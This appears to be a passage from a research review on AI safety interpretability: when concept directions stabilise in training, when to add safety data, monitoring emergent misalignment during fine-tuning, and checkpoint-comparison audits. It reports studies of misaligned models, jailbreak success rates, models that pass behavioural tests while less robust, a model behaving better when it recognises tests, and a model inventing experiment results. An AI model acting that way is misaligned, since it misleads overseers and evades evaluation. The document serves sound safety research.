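### When a stable direction gains a new use

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* shows the clearest separation between a concept's direction and the model's behaviour. In OLMo-2-32B, the direction from unpleasant to pleasant feeling had a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the base model and the SFT version, and above 0.999 between the post-trained versions. By this geometric test, the direction had stabilised before post-training began.

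The model's use of the valence direction changed during fine-tuning. The researchers prepared conversations describing two places with arbitrary names and steered along the valence direction only while the model processed the passages about one of them. They then turned steering off and asked the model to choose a place. They also ran the same text without steering to separate the effect of the words from the effect of steering. Steering hardly affected the base model's choice. The effect was still small after SFT and came close to its final size after DPO. Every stage received the same text, so differences in wording can't account for the change.

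Computing every direction from the same passages probably made the cosines somewhat too high, but the contrast with the change in behaviour is large.

Refusal shows a similar separation, but only after SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measured it in released OLMo checkpoints. The base model rarely refused, and removing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and its refusal direction was already close to the final one. Yet removing the direction reduced refusals much less after SFT than after DPO or reinforcement learning. The Llama models fit this pattern, since removing the SFT model's own direction left it refusing 79% of harmful prompts. An SFT model may have other ways to refuse that don't depend on this direction.

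The claim that a concept stabilised in pretraining therefore holds for some concepts and tests but not others. It holds well for the directions of truth and valence, which help to predict ordinary text, but fails for refusal, which base models rarely need. The directions for harmfulness and evaluation awareness shift at SFT but keep some of their earlier form. Even when a direction persists, the behaviour may change, as with the persona traits that became harder to elicit after DPO.

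## Deciding when to intervene in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice, form very early in Olmo 3's pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. They therefore argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, "especially in its earliest stages". They suggest filtering the data, adjusting the gradients or changing the architecture as the directions form.

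This argument also assumes that training can change a concept most easily while the concept is forming. The persona study doesn't test that, and other times could plausibly work better. Before a model can represent malice, it may not be able to learn much about malice from safety data. Once it can, new data could teach it to reject malice, so the concept's early formation might even be a reason to intervene later.

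*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that post-training struggles to remove behaviour learned in pretraining. This favours intervening during pretraining over waiting until post-training, but it doesn't show that the first 1% of pretraining is a better time to intervene than the last 1%.

### Starting safety data earlier or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, they trained each model only on text without harmful content. They trained a fourth model, listed as 100%, without the safety data.

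The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. One version also scattered a special tag through harmful text. A model that has learned to predict this tag can use SafeBeam, a search method that keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

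| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completes harmful prompts | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreak suffixes optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting early did not make the models less useful. Under ordinary sampling, models with earlier starts refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more, but more of their remaining answers were helpful. Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with the 0% start scored highest.

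An earlier start also means more safety data, so quantity and timing could both matter. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the 0% model was trained on the most safety data and was not the safest under ordinary sampling. The error bars cover repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining, so small differences between starting points may be due to chance.

Sam and colleagues also did not measure when the concept of harm formed. By the 20% mark, their models had been trained on 120 billion tokens, about nine times as many as Olmo 3 had when its evil vector first worked. If such directions formed at even roughly the same token count in their models, waiting until well after that point to intervene did no harm under ordinary sampling and may have helped.

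### Did better separation predict safer behaviour?

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe web text, using 500 examples of each and the last token's activation in the final layer. The probes separated the two best in models that were trained on safety data from the start. This advantage was clear with the tag but slight without it. Probes on the first and middle layers showed a similar trend, with weaker separation overall.

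Under ordinary sampling, cleaner separation did not predict safer behaviour. The 0% start had the cleanest separation, but the 20% and 60% starts gave safer base and instruction-tuned models. With SafeBeam, the prediction was right on three of the four tests. The design makes that agreement likely, because SafeBeam relies on the model predicting the tag, which requires it to separate harmful text from harmless text. Even with SafeBeam, the 0% model was not the most resistant to optimised jailbreaks.

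### The same data throughout or only at the end

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found little need to start early. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, then tested whether the models chose an aligned or a misaligned action. They included the documents throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in the last 1% of training. Among base models, later insertion had the larger effect. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%. With one run per condition, this two-point gap could easily be noise. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic data.

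The outcome should be measured after post-training, because post-training can reverse an intervention's apparent effect. In the same study, adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model was less misaligned than the baseline trained without the extra documents.

The best evidence for starting early comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a later study that shares two researchers with the persona study. They inserted short reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents, with an assistant persona commenting on the text in light of a written constitution. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but both were trained on the same set of tokens. This removes the difference in quantity that complicates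 the other two studies.

In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, reflections from the start led to better adherence to the constitution. They also lowered the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with late reflections. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, that gap was only about 4 points. Late reflections worked at least as well for resistance to jailbreaks at both sizes.

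The advantage in moral dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers matched the style of the reflections. It persisted after further training on chemistry, although all the models' scores fell. The chemistry training also weakened jailbreak resistance, raising the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early reflections gave no clear protection against this, but mixing in 5% safety data prevented most of the damage.

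Minder and colleagues conclude that values need shaping from the very beginning. But their early-start model continued to train on reflections until the end of pretraining, so the benefit could come from more varied contexts or longer exposure. A model that received every reflection in the first tenth of training would help separate these explanations. None of the three studies includes such a model or bases its starting points on measurements of a representation.

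For now, a developer concerned mainly with jailbreaks has good reason to start by adding safety data late in training, since this needs no new pretraining run. For broader values, adding reflections throughout pretraining looks promising, but the evidence comes from one training recipe and is based on the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice answers.

Any such gain also has to survive later training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this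 to 13%. Both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a test of what the model knows about the charter would have missed the change.

### Using CKA to choose what to freeze

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) shows how to turn a similarity result into a causal test. It studies encoders, which represent text for tasks such as classification and normally learn by filling in hidden words. Training an encoder on French medical text with next-token prediction for a while, then returning to filling in hidden words, gave better results than filling in hidden words throughout.

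To find out which layers the detour had changed, they compared the two kinds of model using linear CKA on 500 texts. They divided the difference at each layer by the difference that a new random seed produces:

r = (1 − CKA between detour and ordinary model) / (1 − CKA between two ordinary models with different seeds).

The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the layers above. Raw CKA would have been misleading because both kinds of training heavily changed the middle and upper layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie then repeated the detour with the weights of some layers frozen. The table gives average scores on eight medical tasks.

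| Training | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Hidden words throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during it | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen during it | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen after it | 61.2 |

Freezing the lower layers removed most of the gain, but only when they were frozen during the detour. The experiment therefore shows where and when the important change happened, which no similarity curve can do alone. Freezing the middle layers was a necessary control, because freezing any layers might have reduced the gain.

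The remaining 0.4-point advantage over ordinary training was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), but that doesn't prove it was zero. The freezing tests used only one 150-million-parameter model and did not include freezing layers 15 to 21. Copying the detour model's lower layers into the ordinary model made it slightly worse, so those layers help only in combination with the layers they trained with.

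The same design would also work for safety data. If CKA or a concept direction changes unusually at certain layers while a model trains on such data, researchers could freeze those layers in one run and an equal number of other layers in another. If only the first run lost the safety benefit, that would show that the change mattered.

### Monitoring and steering during fine-tuning

Some interventions use a concept direction but do not require knowing when the concept stabilised. The direction only has to work from the start of a fine-tuning run to the end. Most of the evidence on these interventions concerns emergent misalignment.

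In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) computed directions for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, before fine-tuning. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A regression model fitted on earlier runs then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

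On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor based on a single evil persona vector missed 3.7% and wrongly flagged 25.5%, and one based on seven random directions missed 43.9%. In a matched test, harmless training data sometimes moved the activations more than half as far as harmful data did, so the amount of movement alone is a poor warning sign.

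The monitor rarely gives advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint at which behaviour crossed the danger threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. The monitor mainly helps researchers decide when to run a more demanding behavioural test. It also needs recalibration when the set-up changes. With nonlinear regression, it missed nearly every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the researchers refitted it.

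Preventive steering changes training by using a vector to steer the model towards evil during fine-tuning, then removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the harmful examples put less pressure on the weights to learn it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 97% on average across four datasets.

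However, steering with the evil vector failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but with steering, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength. Mixing in 5% carefully selected safe examples reduced emergent misalignment almost as much (94%) as steering did and needed no concept direction. In the reinforcement learning test, mixing in randomly chosen safe examples did not impede learning.

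Another option is to remove the direction rather than add it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, which would be a serious drawback if that behaviour were useful. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which studies a larger Qwen model, warns that with some training data the model may compensate for the missing direction instead of becoming safer.

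### An experiment to test the timing argument

To find out whether stabilisation closes a window for intervention, one would have to give the same safety data before, at and after the measured date. That alone isn't enough, because later data is also fresher in the final model, and a model may become harder to change in general as it trains. A control concept that stabilises much later can separate these effects. The experiment could run as follows:

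1. Pretrain three 1.7-billion-parameter models with different seeds on 600 billion tokens, with no special safety data. Keep the learning rate constant until a final decay.
2. Apply the stabilisation rule to harmfulness and to several harmless traits, such as formality and humour. Choose as the control a trait that stabilises more than twice as late as harmfulness.
3. Return to checkpoints at half the harmfulness date, at the date itself and at twice the date. From each, train one branch with 5 billion tokens of safety documents and another with 5 billion tokens that encourage the control trait. Spread them over the next 10 billion tokens, then finish pretraining as before.
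4. Give every model the same SFT, DPO and further fine-tuning on mathematics.
5. Measure how much each intervention changed the target behaviour compared with the unmodified run from the same seed. For safety, this is the fall in the share of held-out harmful requests that the model answers. For the control, it is the rise in the share of answers that show the trait.

The outcome, the allowed increase in refusals of harmless requests and the size of a meaningful difference should all be fixed before step 3. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses a related outcome, the extent to which DPO or reinforcement learning erodes refusals that SFT had taught. The main comparison would be

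(safety effect before − safety effect after) − (control effect before − control effect after),

where "before" and "after" refer to the harmfulness date. Small trials should first adjust the wording of the documents so that both interventions have similar effects at the earliest point.

The design could fail at step 2. Olmo 3's harm direction turned sharply at SFT, and if a direction keeps turning until the end of pretraining, there is no time left for a later intervention. The researchers would then need to use another property, such as the angles between categories of harm, and choose it before seeing any safety results.

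The experiment would have 18 branches and three unmodified runs. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for six to seven days per run, or about 5,000 processor-hours, so pretraining for all 21 would take at most about 105,000 processor-hours. That is roughly the compute used for five of Tice and colleagues' larger models. Three seeds would reveal only a large effect, and an uncertain result would require more seeds.

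If safety data clearly loses more of its effect than control data over the same stretch of training, that would support intervening early. If the two losses are reliably about equal, the stabilisation date would not help decide when to add safety data. If safety data loses less, that would favour waiting until the concept has stabilised.

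## Using checkpoint comparisons in a safety audit

Suppose an auditor thoroughly tested a model in March and its developer has since trained it further. Repeating every test takes time, so the auditor wants to know whether the model's representations of safety-relevant concepts have changed and whether the March results still apply. Anthropic compares this kind of work to reviewing a software update, where programmers read only the lines that a "diff" tool marks as changed. The analogy is limited because a diff tool lists every changed line, while a whole-layer similarity score can stay near 1 even after a concept has disappeared.

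The auditor's two questions also need different evidence. A comparison of matched prompt pairs can show whether the harmfulness direction has moved by more than a preset margin, and so whether a probe built in March is still likely to work. It can't show that the behavioural results still hold, because a model can start using a concept differently while the concept's direction stays the same, as OLMo-2-32B did with pleasant and unpleasant feeling. A large change is therefore a good reason to rerun the behavioural tests, but a small change is only a weak reason to skip them.

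### What the auditor needs

Comparing two checkpoints requires activations from both, for the same prompts and layers. Explaining a change between them requires more information. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Goodfire needed the preference data, training recipes and evaluations, as well as the intermediate checkpoints, to investigate how preference training affected Olmo. The auditor should also record a hash of each checkpoint to confirm that both files are what the developer says they are.

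The auditor should keep the prompts private until the developer has committed to both checkpoints, because a developer can train a network to produce almost any CKA score on known inputs. If the developer runs the comparison on its own machines, it will see the prompts, so the auditor will need new ones next time.

Both sides should agree in advance on the measure, layer, token position, margin and correction for chance, and on what happens if the result exceeds the margin. Otherwise either side could pick the combination that suits it.

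Auditors should run behavioural tests alongside checkpoint comparisons and estimate the noise in those tests separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Two samples from the same model showed no difference, as expected. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a score averaged across all the questions would have missed the change. Auditors should therefore report each kind of behaviour separately. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library, combines behavioural and internal checks. It scores a checkpoint's safety, reports refusals of harmless requests separately, and locates the refusal direction.

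### RSA as a drift alarm

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, tested whether similarity measures could warn developers that a model had changed for the worse. His drift score is

drift = 1 − Spearman correlation between the two checkpoints' RDMs,

with cosine distances in the RDMs. He calls it "unsupervised Shesha", but it is ordinary RSA subtracted from 1. He compared it with 1 − debiased CKA and with a Procrustes score.

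The first experiment covered 23 pairs of models with between 0.14 and 7 billion parameters. In 22 pairs, the models were a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The remaining pair was two Pythia base models, one trained on deduplicated data. Raju gave every model 50 factual statements, 50 descriptions, 50 instructions and 50 conversational prompts, and averaged the final-layer activations over each prompt's tokens.

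Average drift was 25% by RSA, 13% by CKA and 15% by Procrustes. The gap between RSA and CKA was largest for the Llama models (34.0% against 6.5%) and almost absent for BLOOM. The gap also depended on the type of prompt.

| Prompts | RSA drift divided by CKA drift |
|---|---|
| Factual | 2.37 |
| Descriptive | 2.28 |
| Conversational | 1.82 |
| Instructions | 1.44 |

Raju suggests that instruction tuning reorganises the representation more broadly for prompts unlike the instructions it trains on. The ratios alone can't show this, because a ratio can fall when RSA drift falls or when CKA drift rises. None of the four sets was designed to test harmful requests, so the results also provide little evidence about safety concepts.

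RSA's larger numbers don't show that it is more sensitive, since 25% on one scale and 13% on another may represent the same amount of change. Chat templates could account for part of the gap. Raju applied a template wherever a model had one, so some instruction-tuned models probably received tokens that their base models did not. If those tokens add a similar vector to every prompt's average, they change the cosine distances that RSA uses, while CKA removes most of the shift by centring the data. The Pythia pair, which has no chat model, had an RSA drift of only 10.6%.

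### Why Procrustes raised so many false alarms

Raju measured false alarms in models altered with LoRA, which adds small matrices to a model's weights. He counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. Procrustes raised an alarm in 44% of such cases, and RSA and CKA in 7.3% each. A chart in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for RSA. Both pairs of figures are consistent with 48 alarms for Procrustes and 8 for RSA, out of 109 cases in the text and 124 in the chart, so the RSA rate may be based on only about eight alarms.

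Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold. A related test used the same alarm threshold of 5% for every measure, but the scores grow at different rates. The table shows average drift in 16 language models after Raju injected Gaussian noise.

| Noise level | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
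| 0.10 | 11.9% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

Doubling a small amount of noise roughly doubles the Procrustes score but quadruples the RSA score. Procrustes therefore reaches a 5% threshold after a much smaller change than RSA does. The same threshold also favours RSA over CKA as an early warning, because the RSA score is higher at every noise level. RSA crossed the threshold before CKA in 19 of 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn whole sentences into vectors, and at the same noise level in the other seven.

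The comparison is fairer when each measure has its own threshold, set to produce the same rate of false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, RSA detected 90.2% of the LoRA changes and Procrustes detected 85.4%. Across all thresholds, the AUROC was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA, so the choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of measure.

Changing only the numerical precision of a model's weights can trigger an alarm. Compressing the weights to 4 bits produced an average RSA drift of 3.6% or 6.2%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, with little loss of accuracy. An auditor should load both checkpoints at the same numerical precision.

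### Does random noise resemble training?

Raju also checked whether drift tracked a loss of performance. He added increasing amounts of noise to 15 language models and measured how accurately a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative film reviews using the models' activations. The correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.915 for RSA, 0.912 for CKA and 0.903 for Procrustes.

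These correlations are high largely because more noise changes the distances between prompts more and also makes classification harder. Any measure that rises steadily with noise would do well on this test, which may be why the three are almost equal.

Unlike random noise, training changes some things much more than others. It can delete a weak concept and leave the rest of the layer intact, as in the example where harm disappeared. Training can also cause large drift while improving the model. In the sentence-embedding models, noise that caused an RSA drift of 21% also lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Instruction tuning caused an average drift of 25%, presumably while making most of the models more useful.

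Raju set the size of the LoRA changes through an initialisation scale and describes no training, so they appear to be random too. His results are good evidence that all three measures detect widespread random damage, such as a corrupted file, but weak evidence about fine-tuning that makes a model more willing to help with crime. The 90.2% detection rate may not apply to that kind of change.

### A stability score for a single checkpoint

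Raju uses the name Shesha for another score as well, which is easy to confuse with the drift alarm. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, defines it for one representation at a time. The method randomly divides the columns of activations into two halves, A and B, builds an RDM from each half and correlates the two:

S(X) = average over random splits of Spearman(RDM from A, RDM from B).

In practice, the score is an average over 30 splits of the columns into halves. A score near 1 means that the two halves give much the same pattern of distances between prompts, so the information is spread redundantly across the columns.

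CKA ignores rotation, but this score doesn't. In the four-prompt example, the activations are (10t, h), where t is the topic and h is harm. With only two columns, there is just one way to split them. The first column puts prompts on the same topic together, and the second puts prompts with the same harm label together. The correlation between the two RDMs is −0.5. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives

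((10t − h)/√2, (10t + h)/√2).

Topic now dominates both columns, so the two RDMs are identical and the score rises to 1. The distances between complete activation vectors haven't changed, and CKA between the two versions is 1. A rotation can also lower the score. Raju rotated a representation with a score of 0.903 so that each column held one principal component. The score fell to nearly zero, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

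*The Geometric Canary* attributes the drift alarm's advantage over CKA to this sensitivity to rotation. But the alarm compares complete RDMs based on cosine distance, which rotation doesn't change, so the explanation can't be right for the drift scores.

A more basic limitation for an auditor is that two checkpoints could both have a feature-split score of 0.9 while arranging the prompts in completely different ways, because the method does not compare them. The score is also a poor guide to any particular concept. In 35 sentence-embedding models, Raju measured how much a probe's accuracy on film reviews fell when the activations were pushed along a sentiment direction. The drop had a correlation of only 0.10 with the feature-split score, but 0.96 with RSA against a hypothesis RDM built from the sentiment labels.

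### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good alarm produces mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. Suppose an auditor makes 200 checkpoint comparisons, of which two span a harmful change. The alarm detects 90% of harmful changes and also goes off in 5% of the other comparisons. These rates are close to Raju's best result, and it is generous to assume that they hold for real training. The expected numbers are

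false alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8.

Only about 15% of the alarms would be real. If detections are independent, the auditor would also have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two harmful changes. At the 44% false-alarm rate that Raju reports for Procrustes, the auditor would get about 87 false alarms.

The alarm is still useful because it reduces the number of comparisons that need a closer look from 200 to about 12. If a behavioural test with the same error rates then checked each alarm, and its errors were independent of the alarm's, about 0.5 false alarms and 1.6 true ones would remain. Checking an RSA alarm with CKA would help much less, since both use the same activations and tend to rise together. False alarms may also come in clusters, because neighbouring comparisons share a checkpoint.

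A comparison with no alarm would also be somewhat reassuring, because under these assumptions it lowers the chance of a harmful change from 1% to about 0.1%. But this holds only for harmful changes like those used to estimate the 90% detection rate.

Measuring specific traits can work better. Nghiem and colleagues tested a monitor on 468 fine-tuning checkpoints. At its error rates, the same 200 comparisons would give about four false alarms and two true alarms. However, the monitor was trained on earlier runs with known misalignment, which an auditor looking for a new problem wouldn't have.

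### Models that behave alike but differ inside

Two studies from 2026 show that behavioural tests alone can miss differences between models. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other trained on harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. Afterwards, both complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful test requests on average, so a behavioural audit would have rated them equally safe.

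To compare the models' internals, Yang and colleagues translated each activation into a list of the 20 vocabulary items it most strongly suggested. A language model then counted the items that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, with no information about which model had produced each list. The researchers fixed this procedure before comparing the models. On average, the models with a harmful history had more such items at all three sizes tested (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters), but the gap was small, at most about 0.1 items per list.

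When both models in a pair trained on the same new harmful data, the one with the harmful history generally became unsafe faster. At 4 billion parameters, it complied with 45% of harmful requests early in this training, compared with 33% for the other model, although the two later converged. The 4-billion-parameter models also had the largest internal gap, but three sizes are too few to show that the internal count predicts how quickly a model will become unsafe.

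In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that matched their safe originals on behavioural tests and on a fixed internal probe but were less robust. They present this as proof that such models can exist and don't claim that ordinary training produces them.

Both studies give auditors a reason to look inside a model, because behaviour on a set of prompts doesn't reveal how easily that behaviour could change. They also give auditors a reason not to judge a model safe from a single internal score. Jiang and colleagues' probe gave the less robust models the same result as the safe ones. Yang and colleagues' result depended on how they translated activations into words. With a simpler method, the gap in the smallest model fell from 0.11 to slightly below zero in the one training run they used for this check.

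An audit can instead use the internal comparison to decide which further tests to run.

| Concept comparison | Behavioural tests | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Change smaller than the margin | No change | Keep the existing probes and rerun a sample of the older tests |
| Change smaller than the margin | Worse | Act on the behaviour, since the model may be using the concept differently |
| Change larger than the margin | No change | Refit the probes, try new kinds of prompts and test how well safety survives further training |
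| Change larger than the margin | Worse | Repeat the full safety evaluation |

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a pre-release safety assessment that compared an earlier training snapshot with the final model. Instead of RSA, CKA or Procrustes, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, which people can then try to label. On tests for misaligned behaviour, features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" became more active over training. Anthropic interprets this as the model increasingly recognising that it was in a test.

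The researchers then checked whether this recognition affected behaviour. In 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions, the final model took none. When they suppressed features or directions related to recognising tests, it took misaligned actions in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios, depending on which they suppressed. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. Suppressing test recognition had a larger effect on the earlier snapshot, which suggests that the model's behaviour had also improved for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

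This result is relevant to whether old tests still apply. If a later checkpoint is better at recognising a test, its score may have improved partly for that reason, so the auditor needs more realistic tests as well as a comparison of scores. Anthropic recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

A checkpoint comparison could help with a more recent assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that evaluations used the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. One exception is the analysis of the model's internals, which used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Every activation came from an early snapshot. In one example, the descriptions indicated that the model knew it had invented the results of an experiment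 it never ran. The analysis doesn't compare those activations with the final model's. An auditor could run the same transcripts through both snapshots and compare the activations on matched examples of honest and invented results, which would help show whether the finding still applied to the released model.
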